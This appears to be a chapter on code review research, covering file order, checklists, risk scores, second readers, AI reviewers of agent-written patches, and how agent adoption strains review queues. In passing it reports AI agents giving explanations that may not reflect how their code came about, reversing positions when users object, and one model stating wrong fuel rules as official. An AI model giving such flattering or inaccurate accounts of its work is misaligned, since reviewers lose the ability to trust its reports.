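GitHub and Gerrit list the files in a change alphabetically. According to slides by Bacchelli (2022), more than half of reviews began with the first file shown, and almost 40 percent of reviewers' moves between files were to the next one in the list. A file's name therefore affects how early reviewers read it.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a file's position in a change affects what reviewers find. They asked 106 people to review a change of five short files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. About half of the participants saw those two files in swapped positions. One defect left customers at membership level 2 out of a 10 percent discount meant for levels 2 to 4. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program add the default shipping charge to British orders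 on top of the British one.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference was significant for the discount rule (p = 0.011) but not for the missing "break" (p = 0.35). Fregnan and colleagues describe the first result as 64 percent lower odds. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) restates it as developers being 64 percent less likely to find defects in the last file. This is too strong, because 64 percent is the drop in the odds, from 34:22 to 18:32. The share of people who found the defect fell by 41 percent, and the result applies to only one of the two defects.

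Participants had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of them thought that a defect's position hadn't affected whether they found it. But 64 percent of the 1,355 developers surveyed for *Breaking the Alphabet* feared that the default order could make them miss bugs, and only 10 percent considered it the best order. Perhaps people recognize the problem in general but don't notice it in their own reviews.

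Data from real projects are consistent with the experiment but add little support. *Does Order Matter?* analyzed 330,343 pull requests and found that 56.7 percent of files in first position were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5 percent in thirtieth position. But only long pull requests have a thirtieth file, and alphabetical order groups files by folder, so the files at the end may differ in kind from those at the start.

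In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli list six principles from their earlier work for ordering the parts of a code change. The most important is to put related parts as close together as possible. If parts *a* and *b* are related and *c* is not, then *a, b, c* and *c, a, b* are both better than *a, c, b*. Another principle is to show information before the reader needs it, but grouping takes priority if the two conflict.

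The researchers tested these principles on 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, who each reviewed one small change and two larger ones. Reviewers tended to find defects faster with a better order, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had recruited fewer people than planned.

The experiment also measured working memory, the short-term storage that people use while processing information. Reviewers with more of it did moderately better at finding "delocalized" defects, which require combining knowledge of several parts of the code. It made almost no difference for other defects. The conflict between the averaging function and the shortened list of days is a delocalized defect. Grouping should help most with such defects, since the reviewer has less to remember between one part and the next, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

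An author who can't change the order of the files can still say in the description where to start, as Fregnan and colleagues suggest. This works only if the author knows which parts are risky. An agent that hasn't identified its loop count as a risk may direct reviewers to another file first and leave the defect for when they are least attentive. Some file always comes last, and a reviewer can compensate by returning to it after a break.

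### Having the author annotate the change

Before requesting a review, an author can go through the diff and add notes for the reviewer explaining, for example, why a condition changed or which function matters most. Authors did this in about 15 percent of reviews in the Cisco study. According to AgileConnection, reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes.

Smart Bear saw two opposite explanations. Authors may notice their own mistakes while explaining the code and fix them before anyone else looks. Or the notes may lull reviewers into checking that the code does what the author says, without asking whether it should. The review log would look the same either way:

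```
no self-review:           10 defects reach reviewers, 2 found, 8 escape
author fixes six first:    4 defects reach reviewers, 2 found, 2 escape
```

To decide between the explanations, the company examined 300 annotated reviews. In many of them, reviewers disputed the author's notes or considered effects elsewhere in the program, so the company chose the favorable explanation. This is reasonable evidence that the notes hadn't stopped reviewers from thinking, but it doesn't show that the authors had fixed anything beforehand. Authors who chose to write notes may also have been more careful than the rest, or their changes may have been easier.

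An experiment could settle the question by asking a random half of authors to annotate their changes. Comparing the code before and after annotation would show what the authors fixed. Planting defects after the authors finish their notes would test how well reviewers still read the code.

An agent can annotate its own change in seconds, but its notes are a poor substitute for a colleague's. Annotating is supposed to help because a person has to reread the code to explain it, whereas an agent can write a fluent summary without rechecking anything. A team that wants a second check can ask the agent for one directly.

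The explanation may also be unreliable. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Lo Gullstrand Heander and colleagues point out that reviewers can't question a language model about its intentions as they would a coworker. Even a record of its reasoning may be a plausible story that doesn't describe how the code came about. They add that agents may completely reverse their position when a user objects, so an agent's agreement with a reviewer's comment is weak evidence that the comment was right.

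A misunderstanding of the task will usually appear in both the code and the agent's explanation of it. If a shop owner meant seven trading days and the agent assumed seven calendar days, it will also write "calendar days" in its summary, and a reviewer who only compares the summary with the code will find nothing wrong.

The summary is more useful as a list of claims that the reviewer can check by predicting a result and then running the code. It also makes sense to read the owner's original request before the agent's account of it.

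Alternatively, the person who assigned the task could write the notes themselves instead of pasting in the agent's summary. They would have to understand the agent's change to explain it, so at least one person would understand it before the review began.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

Fagan's inspectors used checklists, and reviewers can too. For the sales chart, a short one might ask:

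- What does the function return for an empty list, or for one shorter than the window?
- Does the loop include the first and last items?
- Where does the code reject bad values from users?
- What other code relies on the data that this change alters?

The last two questions are about missing checks and conflicts with other code, which are hard to see in a diff.

In a University of Zurich study described in the research magazine Horizons, Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves tested checklists on 70 developers, who each reviewed three changes. One group reviewed in their own way, another used a checklist, and a third used a guided checklist, in which the review tool took them step by step through the items that applied to the change.

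The guided checklist helped with the small change, and the plain checklist helped with one of the two larger ones. Overall, guidance was only weakly linked to performance. Most participants had little or no experience of code review and found few defects whichever method they used, so the experiment provides little evidence about experienced reviewers. The magazine's summary, that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient, is true of some tasks at most. Checklists can also make reviews worse if reviewers stop looking once they have answered every question.

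Asking reviewers to look for security problems had a much larger effect in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, raising the detection rate for each of the two planted faults by at least 40 percentage points. A team could add such an instruction to its pull-request template with almost no effort.

The gain may shrink with repetition. Participants saw the instruction once, but a reviewer who sees it on every pull request may soon stop reading it. It may be better to show it only on changes that handle passwords, payments or user input. The instruction also can't supply knowledge that a reviewer lacks, and neither did the warning in the vacation experiment.

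Directing reviewers to one kind of defect may not make them miss others. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) showed reviewers an existing comment about a bug, expecting them to look for more bugs of that type and overlook the rest. According to Fregnan and colleagues, that didn't happen, and the comment instead reminded reviewers of bugs that developers don't usually look for. This evidence is indirect, because a comment about one bug is not the same as an instruction to look for security faults.

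### Reading the tests first

A reviewer can read the automated tests before the code they check. The tests show what the author expected the code to do and which behavior is untested. The test for the sales chart checks only the first average, so a reviewer who has just read it knows that the last average is untested and has a reason to examine the end of the loop.

Reviewers tend to neglect tests. Bacchelli notes that developers consider test code less important than the code that users run. In the 219,476 pull requests that Fregnan and colleagues analyzed, test files received fewer comments than other files, even after accounting for file size and position in the list of files.

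Neither finding shows that people who start with the tests catch more defects. Reviewers who read the tests first also reach the main code later, when their attention may have dropped. If an agent wrote the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding, the tests will make the mistake look intended.

### Showing where past defects occurred

In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues built a prototype review tool, Gherald, that shows how often people have had to fix the code that a change touches. They first tried a model that predicts which changes are defective, but 51 percent of its warnings were wrong on one project and 70 percent on another. Gherald instead gives separate risk scores for the author, the files and the methods (named blocks of code) in a change, along with the history behind each score.

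The researchers tested Gherald on 48 people, 26 with the tool and 22 without. Each reviewed three past changes to a library of Java utilities, which contained two or three defects that its maintainers later discovered. Both groups ranked the changes by risk before reviewing them.

| | With Gherald | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of known defects found | 30% | 12% |
| People who found at least one | 13 of 26 | 5 of 22 |
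| Average known defects found per hour | 1.38 | 0.71 |

The difference in the share of defects found was significant (p = 0.03), but only on a one-sided test, which can detect improvement but not harm. The difference in speed narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.0503). The study had fewer than half of the 106 participants the researchers had calculated they needed, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

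The author score would need rethinking for agents. Gherald calculates it as

```
author risk = 1 − (project experience + recent activity + file expertise) / 3
```

with experience and activity measured against the project's other authors. An agent that writes most of a team's changes would score close to 1 on all three measures, so its risk would be close to zero. For a person, a long record usually means knowing the code well. An agent may have made hundreds of changes to a file and remember none of them. Until somebody tests a better measure, the history of the files is a safer guide.

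Risk scores also don't show what is wrong with a change. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognize a fault won't gain it by learning that the file has a history of defects, and a low score could encourage reviewers to skim.

### Adding a second reader

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) varied the number of reviewers on a real project. Over 18 months, a group at Lucent Technologies held 88 inspections while building a compiler for the programmers of a telephone switch. For each piece of code, about 300 lines on average, the researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers, working as one team or two. In some of the two-team inspections, the code's author had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team began.

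Two reviewers found more defects per thousand lines than one, but four found no more than two. Splitting the same number of reviewers into two teams made no difference to how many defects they found. Repairing the code between the two teams' inspections also made no difference, and with two-person teams it lengthened the typical wait before the final meeting from 10 working days to 20. The researchers concluded that two reviewers could replace the usual four.

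The study measured the density of defects found, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Random assignment makes this less of a problem than at Cisco, since no group should have received systematically worse code. But only seven inspections had a single reviewer and only 13 had a team of four, so the comparisons are rough.

The result for four reviewers is also hard to explain. Each reviewer in a larger team found about as many defects as each reviewer in a smaller one, and teammates rarely found the same defects, so four people should have found clearly more than two. The researchers noticed that larger teams dismissed more of their members' reports at the meeting, and wondered whether some of those reports were correct. Reviewers today seldom hold such a meeting, so the limit of two may not apply to them.

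Simple probability gives an idea of what a second reader could add. If each reader finds 50 percent of defects, and one reader's misses say nothing about the other's, both will miss a defect half of half the time:

```
pair's detection rate = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%
```

In practice, a defect that one person misses is often one that the other will miss too. Imagine that half of the defects are easy, so that each reader has a 90 percent chance of finding them, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. Each reader still finds 50 percent overall, but the pair does much worse than before:

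```
easy defects:  1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%
hard defects:  1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%
all defects:   (99% + 19%) / 2 = 59%
```

The second reader now adds nine points instead of 25. In general, the pair's rate falls short of the independent case by the variance of the detection rate across defects. Here every defect's detection rate is 0.4 above or below the average of 0.5, so the variance is 0.4², or 0.16, which is the 16-point gap between 75 and 59 percent. If every reader found the same half of the defects and missed the rest, a second reader would add nothing.

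In the trial run for the Gherald experiment, none of the 20 computer science students who took part found the defects in three changes that dealt with hexadecimal and octal numbers. Adding more students with the same blind spot would probably have helped little, but one programmer who knew those number formats well might have found the defects.

The second reader should therefore differ from the first. One could know the business and the other the surrounding code, or one could concentrate on security. Porter's reviewers all had the same general instruction to find defects, so the study doesn't show how well dividing the review this way works.

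Two readers can also go through the files in opposite orders. The detection rate for the discount rule was 61 percent when its file came first and 36 percent when it came last. If both people read the file last, the chance that at least one finds the defect is 1 − 0.64², or 59 percent. If one reads it first and the other last, the chance is 1 − 0.39 × 0.64, or 75 percent. The chance for a defect in the other file falls from 85 to 75 percent, so the average gain is only about three points, and the main benefit is that no file comes last for everyone.

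A second reader can make the first less careful. If each relaxes because someone else is also checking, and their individual rates of finding defects drop from 50 to 29 percent, the pair finds 1 − 0.71², or about 50 percent, which is no more than one reader found alone before relaxing.

### A guided route through a large AI-written change

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues designed a tool specifically for reviewing agents' multi-file changes. Seventeen practitioners listed the problems they had with such changes, and seven of them returned to sketch solutions. When the group voted on which problems were dangerous, 12 of the 17 votes went to problems with trust. The practitioners couldn't tell which parts of a change needed close reading, because the agent presented every part with the same confidence.

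Their design shows the reviewer the change at three levels of detail. The overview explains the change with diagrams and a walk-through of the agent's reasoning. The file level marks risky files and lines and shows another model's assessment of them. At the most detailed level, the tool divides the change into "chunks", the smallest sets of edits that can be applied together without breaking the build or the tests. It links each chunk to the part of the request it addresses.

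The researchers showed an animated prototype to software professionals and discarded 54 of the 97 responses because they appeared to come from language models. The remaining 43 people rated the three levels between 3.5 and 3.9 out of 5, with the chunks highest, and 63 percent expected the tool to reduce their reviewing effort. About a third of them had taken part in the earlier workshops, which may have made them more favorable.

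Nobody reviewed code with the prototype, so *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* provides no detection rate. The prototype's chunks are a form of splitting, and its walk-through is an agent's explanation of its own work. Both practices have had mixed results. Its risk markings treat rarely changed files as risky, whereas Gherald scores the file with more recent changes higher when two files have the same proportion of bugs. Either rule could direct reviewers to the wrong place, and a trial with seeded defects would be needed to show which one helps.

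### The practices compared

| Practice | Measured effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a change by purpose | Defects found: 48% in one pull request, 40% in two (not significant). False alarms fell from six to one. No significant difference in time | One experiment with 28 people |
| Grouping related parts | No significant effect | One experiment with 50 people, fewer than planned |
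| Showing a file first instead of last | Detection rose from 36% to 61% for one defect and from 43% to 52% for another (second not significant) | One experiment with 106 people, supported by comment data |
| Author's notes | Hardly any defects found in annotated changes, for unclear reasons | Weak: authors chose whether to annotate |
| Agent's own explanation | Not measured | Argument only |
| Checklists | Helped with some changes; weak effect overall | One experiment with 70 people, mostly new to reviewing |
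| Instruction to look for security faults | Detection rose from 3% to 46% and from 21% to 61% | Large effect in one experiment with 150 people; lasting effect unknown |
| Reading tests first | No detection rate | Indirect: reviewers comment less on test files |
| Showing past defects | Detection rose from 12% to 30% | One experiment with 48 people, fewer than half the number planned |
| Second reviewer | More defects per thousand lines than with one; no further gain with four | Randomized trial of 88 real inspections, but few with one reviewer |
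| Three-level review tool | Not measured; 63% expected less effort | Opinions of 43 people about a prototype |

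## Adding tests, specifications and AI reviewers

Two careful readers can both miss a fault if neither knows the rule that the code breaks. Zietsman (2026) tested AI reviewers on a function with a fault of this kind. It calculates an aircraft's final reserve, the fuel that should still be in the tanks at landing. International rules set the reserve at 30 minutes' flying for a jet and 45 for a piston-engine aircraft, but the function had the two numbers swapped. In simplified form:

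```
def final_reserve_minutes(engine):
    if engine == "jet":
        return 45
    return 30
```

The code runs and looks reasonable, because a bigger aircraft might seem to need a bigger reserve.

### One wrong rule, checked four ways

A test finds this fault only if whoever writes it knows the rule. A test that expects 30 minutes for a jet will fail, so the team learns of the mistake before anyone opens the diff. If an agent writes the test by looking at the function, the test will probably expect 45 minutes and pass.

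A specification is a written account of what the code should do. Zietsman used executable specifications, which are scenarios in near-ordinary English that a program can run as tests:

```
Given a jet aircraft
When I calculate its final reserve
Then the result is 30 minutes
```

This scenario fails too. Its advantage over an ordinary test is that a pilot who can't read code can check it.

Without a specification, an AI reviewer relies on what its model learned in training. Four AI reviewers each examined the function five times. Gemini found the swap every time, while Codex, Amazon Q and Claude never did. Claude presented the swapped numbers as the official rule in all five of its reviews.

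Zietsman didn't test people. A pilot would probably notice the swap, but a programmer who knows nothing about aviation has little basis for noticing it. That programmer can still ask where the numbers came from and withhold approval until someone answers.

Finding the missing "+ 1" in the sales chart is easier because it requires no knowledge of the shop. In Zietsman's first experiment, Claude found five textbook faults of this kind in every run.

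Tests can also catch conflicts with code that the diff doesn't show, such as the later change to the sales chart that removed days without sales. A test would have caught that conflict if it started from raw sales records that included a closed day and checked the final averages, but not if it passed a ready-made list straight to the averaging function.

### What a written rule adds

The fuel function was one of five in Zietsman's third experiment, each of which broke a rule from a specialist field. The table shows how many of five reviews found each fault.

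| Rule the function broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jets and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Boundary between "gas days" in the energy industry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Codes that can't be a patient's principal diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

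The AI reviewers found the fault in 57 of 100 reviews, and the executable scenarios caught all five faults. The comparison favors the scenarios because their author knew which faults to target. It shows that a correct written rule can expose a violation, but not that a team would have thought to write that rule. Five functions are also too few to estimate a detection rate.

A mistake in the second experiment suggests that a plain sentence stating a rule can also help Claude find faults. The functions' descriptions originally stated the rules, so Claude could compare each description with the code. Zietsman noticed this, replaced the descriptions with neutral ones and reran the reviews. Claude then found three of the five faults in every run and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never found the fifth, a wrong method of estimating interest rates between known points.

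An AI reviewer can also misjudge code when the requirements are written in prose. According to Zietsman's summary, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often marked correct code as violating its requirements when the prompt added reasoning steps. An executable scenario avoids that problem because it compares the code's result with a fixed value.

Checking code against specifications misses several kinds of defect. Zietsman's list includes timing faults that appear only in a running system, departures from an unwritten design, and errors in the specifications themselves. For example, if a shop owner meant seven trading days but the scenario was written with "seven days", checking code against it can't reveal the mistake.

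### Tests from the agent that wrote the code

An agent's tests can repeat the mistakes in its code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a model that treated a faulty function's behavior as intended and wrote a test asserting the wrong result, although it asserted the right result when the function was correct.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), an average of only 2.98 percent of the tests that models generated from buggy code exposed the bug by failing on the buggy version and passing on the repaired one. The models also wrote substantially more tests that pass on the buggy version and fail on the repaired one than they did when given correct code. Such tests do lasting harm because they make a correct fix look like an error.

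The 2.98 percent is a share of tests. Even a good set of tests mostly checks behavior that already works, so a low share doesn't mean that 97 percent of bugs would go undetected.

Models write much more useful tests when they know what went wrong. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model given each bug's description and fix wrote tests that caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs. The projects' existing human-written tests caught five, but people had written those without knowing about the bugs, so the result doesn't show that models are better testers. It does support having an agent write a test for every diagnosed bug, to catch the bug if it returns.

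For a new change, a reviewer should ask where the tests' expected results came from. A team can have a separate AI session write tests from the original request without seeing the code. The tests then can't copy the code's mistakes, although both sessions may still misread the request in the same way.

### AI reviewers and wrong patches that pass the tests

An AI reviewer is most useful if it catches defects that the tests miss. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers do this, using 90 patches that agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were judged wrong, nearly all because they failed a stronger set of tests. In November 2026, three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three "effort" settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The models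 had the original request and the whole codebase, and they could write and run their own tests.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 | 27 of 55 | 3 of 35 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 | 28 of 55 | 4 of 35 |

At high effort, Opus rejected 55 percent of the wrong patches, and each review cost 12 cents on average. Suppose 100 patches pass a project's tests and 17 of them are wrong, which is close to the benchmark's proportion for Django. At these rates, Opus would reject about nine of the 17 wrong patches and accept the other eight. It would also reject about five of the 83 correct ones. This makes it a worthwhile filter, but a team that merged every patch Opus accepted would still regularly merge faulty code.

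The 55 percent isn't comparable with a human reader's roughly even chance of finding an ordinary fault, because the benchmark's tests had already removed the easier defects and no person reviewed these patches for comparison.

The stronger tests may also check for behavior that the requests didn't require. Shen and colleagues had a model judge whether each request required the behavior that the failing test checked. It found a clear requirement for only six of the 55 wrong patches and no requirement for 32. Opus at high effort accepted one of the six and 17 of the 32. Some of its apparent misses may therefore have been reasonable decisions, though one model's judgments aren't enough to establish that.

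Across all models and settings, the AI reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their comments described the defect. A team that reads only the verdicts misses these comments. Someone who knows what the software is for may recognize such a comment as a reason to stop the merge.

### Whether a different model sees more

Zietsman argues that AI review is circular when the agent and the reviewer have only the code. Models trained on similar data tend to make the same errors, so the error that leads the agent to write 45 minutes may also lead the reviewer to accept it. On GitHub, the author and the reviewer are often the same product. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) counted 208,145 agent-written pull requests reviewed by the same AI product and 45,269 reviewed by a different one. Different products can run on the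 same model, so even the smaller number overstates how often the reviewer is a different model.

A model would gain nothing from reviewing its own work if its blind spots were the same every time. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex, running GPT-5.5, solve 116 programming problems. Each then reviewed its own solutions and the other's, and could rewrite the code but not run it.

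| Author | Reviewer | Failing solutions repaired | Working solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Codex repaired most of its own failures, although a second attempt without review might also have repaired some of them. Claude repaired a few more of Codex's failures, but it was also better at programming. On Claude's ten failures, Codex did no better than Claude, and it broke 13 working solutions. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it was a different model from the author.

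Song (2026) had the same difficulty in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by a Claude model. Ten of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 43 percent of the errors, while one such review plus one by a model from another company found 57 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models.

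The overlap between reviewers gives a more direct measure of shared blind spots. In Shen's experiment, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. Together they rejected 34:

```
if their misses were unrelated:  1 − (26/55) × (28/55) ≈ 76%
actual result:                   34 / 55              ≈ 62%
```

Adding Haiku raised the share from 53 to 62 percent, a much smaller gain than an independent reviewer would have produced. This may be partly because both models belong to the Claude family, but some of the shortfall would occur with any two reviewers, because some defects are hard for everyone to catch.

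Zietsman's panel included models from three families. Claude and Codex each missed 40 percent of the faults, Gemini 20 percent and Amazon Q 72 percent. If their misses had been unrelated, all four would have missed the same fault only about 2 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.72). But they missed the diagnosis rule in all 20 reviews. The calculation is only illustrative, because the panel reviewed so few functions and Amazon Q runs on a Claude model, so its misses may be related to Claude's. Gemini's success with the fuel reserves shows that adding another model family can help, though it didn't help with the diagnosis rule. No model can check code against a company's unpublished rules until someone writes them down where the model can read them.

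### Giving a person the AI's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment on how starting from an AI's review affects human code review. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, and 29 professionals completed 72 reviews. In a third of the reviews, the professionals worked without help. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which then used GPT-4. In the rest, they started from a complete list of the planted issues, which the researchers had written but presented as AI-generated.

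| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews already identified 42 percent of the planted issues on average, so the professionals who started from them added very little. They reported more issues in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Their comments also clustered on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned. One bug GPT-4 missed was a conversion to hexadecimal (base 16) that used base 8. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

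If the professionals had found their usual half of the issues before reading GPT-4's review, and the two had missed issues independently, together they would have found about 71 percent (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). They actually found 50 percent, which suggests that GPT-4's review partly replaced their own search. But the experiment was small. If the rate without GPT-4's review is 50 percent, the margin of error means the true rate with it could be anywhere from about 33 to 66 percent. Most of the planted issues were also maintainability problems, not defects as defined here.

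Spadini and colleagues found no such narrowing when reviewers saw a single existing comment. A full review may have a stronger effect because it looks finished.

These results describe a model from before 2025, and a current one would find more. But *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still relies on a controlled study with these findings, which suggests that nobody has published a comparable experiment with current models. The complete list gives some idea of how a better AI review might work. People accepted nearly everything on it but saved no time, because they still had to check each item. Because the list was complete, the experiment can't show whether people would notice what a good but incomplete review leaves out.

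Two other studies support letting people review first. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT repeated only 10 percent of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested on 179 pull requests, but about 40 percent of its additional suggestions were meaningful. The two lists are worth combining because they overlap so little. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial at Meta in late 2024, in which reviewers spent 5.5 percent longer on a change when they could see AI-written fixes for their comments. The slowdown disappeared when the tool collapsed the fixes for reviewers and showed them in full only to authors. The trial did not measure how many defects reviewers found.

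### Why adoption doesn't measure correctness

Code authors act on AI reviewers' suggestions much less often than on human reviewers'. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Code authors adopted 16.6 percent of the 88,011 specific edits that AI reviewers proposed, compared with 56.5 percent of the 25,673 that human reviewers proposed.

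A developer may adopt a harmless renaming and ignore a correct bug report, or adopt an edit that is wrong. Developers may also feel obliged to satisfy a colleague whose approval they need, but not a bot. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that people had replied to but not adopted. Of these, 28.7 percent were incorrect and 16.4 percent were unnecessary. For another 24.0 percent, someone had fixed the code in a different way. An adoption rate counts these as failures, even though the reviewer may have pointed to a real problem.

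The adoption rate also hides the number of suggestions. For those about defects:

```
AI reviewers:     33,019 suggestions × 16.7% ≈ 5,500 adopted
human reviewers:     616 suggestions × 53.7% ≈   330 adopted
```

AI reviewers made about 17 times as many adopted suggestions about defects as human reviewers did, along with about 27,500 that authors didn't adopt. The ratio overstates the AI reviewers' contribution because the human total leaves out defects that people described without proposing an edit.

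Merge rates have a similar weakness. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026), projects merged 45.2 percent of the pull requests that only AI systems had reviewed and 68.4 percent of those that only people had reviewed. The researchers attribute part of the gap to noisy AI comments, but people may have chosen to review changes they already wanted.

Testing reviewers on known defects is a better measure. Each of the 174 cases in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) contains one, and the benchmark counts how often at least one of a reviewer's comments identifies it. Other useful comments are scored separately, so a reviewer can't raise its detection score with good advice about style.

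### What to run before a person reads

No experiment has tested a complete sequence of these aids, but the evidence supports this order:

1. Before the agent starts, the person who wants the change writes a few examples with expected results, including an unusual case. For the sales chart, one could show a week with a closed day. The agent may turn the examples into tests but may not alter the expected results.
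2. Automated checks compile the finished code, run static analysis, and run the new and existing tests. The agent fixes whatever fails.
3. A capable AI reviewer, preferably from another model family, examines the change in a fresh session, with access to the request and the examples. It sends its comments to the agent and demonstrates each alleged defect with an input that triggers it. In Shen's experiment, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included a demonstration of this kind. After any repair, all the tests run again, since a reviewer's correction can break working code.
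4. A person reads the change with the AI's comments hidden, records their own findings, and only then opens the comments, including those on changes that the AI reviewer passed.

By the fourth step, the human reviewer should judge whether the examples express what the business wants, look for cases nobody thought of, and check whether the change conflicts with other code or plans. They should also decide whether any defect that the AI reviewer described but let pass is serious enough to stop the merge. They shouldn't need to work out details such as whether a loop stops one item early.

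Human reviewers already do some of this. In Zhong's data, 17 percent of their opening comments on agent-written code were questions about its purpose or context, while over 95 percent of AI reviewers' comments proposed improvements or reported defects. A useful review of the fuel function could consist of asking where the 45 and the 30 came from and checking the answer against the published rule.

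## Dividing reviewing time among many changes

A reviewer with a long queue may not have the few minutes it takes to ask where the 45 and the 30 came from. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that figure for September 2026. Agents opened more than 40 percent of GitHub's pull requests that month, up from 17 percent in March.

### Firms before and after adopting agents

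*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records cover GitHub activity, tasks in the issue tracker Jira, calendars and the use of AI coding tools. Firms adopted agents at different times, so the two economists could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes over the same months at firms that hadn't.

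Economists call this design difference-in-differences. Suppose comments per change fall from 4.0 to 3.5 at adopting firms and from 4.0 to 2.5 at the others. The estimated effect of agents is +1.0, even though comments fell in both groups. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without agents. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because legal approval, security checks and small trials take longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

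The November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main results:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks (resolved Jira issues) | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
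| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labor spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labor spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Firms wrote far more code but finished only slightly more work, a gap that Chen and Stratton attribute to review. In their August version, which covered a somewhat different set of firms, they also reported that a larger share of changes needed revisions after firms adopted agents. Each revised change has to wait for review again.

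Longer approval times don't show that people read more closely, because waiting grows faster than the workload. For a single reviewer who receives requests at random moments, a standard formula from queueing theory is

```
average time to approval = time per review / (1 − share of available time in use)
```

Suppose a review takes an hour and requests fill half of the time a reviewer has for them. If requests then rise by 35.7 percent:

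```
before:  1 / (1 − 0.50)         = 2.0 hours
after:   1 / (1 − 0.50 × 1.357) ≈ 3.1 hours
```

Approval takes about 55 percent longer, though the reviewer reads at the same speed as before. The 55 percent figure is close to the measured 56.1 percent only by coincidence, because the starting workload is invented.

Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it unread. The study changed his mind, and he now thinks the typical firm reviews code more closely. The rise in comments supports this view, but review labor rose by 43.4 percent and lines of code by 44 percent, so if the two estimates are comparable, the time spent per line barely changed.

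The steady number of bug reports is also hard to interpret. Imagine a firm whose changes used to contain 100 defects, of which reviewers caught 50. The same number of defects could escape after adoption in at least two ways:

```
as many defects per pull request:  136 present, 86 caught, 50 escape  (detection rate 63%)
fewer defects per pull request:    100 present, 50 caught, 50 escape  (detection rate 50%)
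```

Chen and Stratton's model implies that agents' pull requests are lower quality, which would favor the first explanation. But people can only report bugs they have noticed, and the paper has no data on outages. Woodruff adds that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

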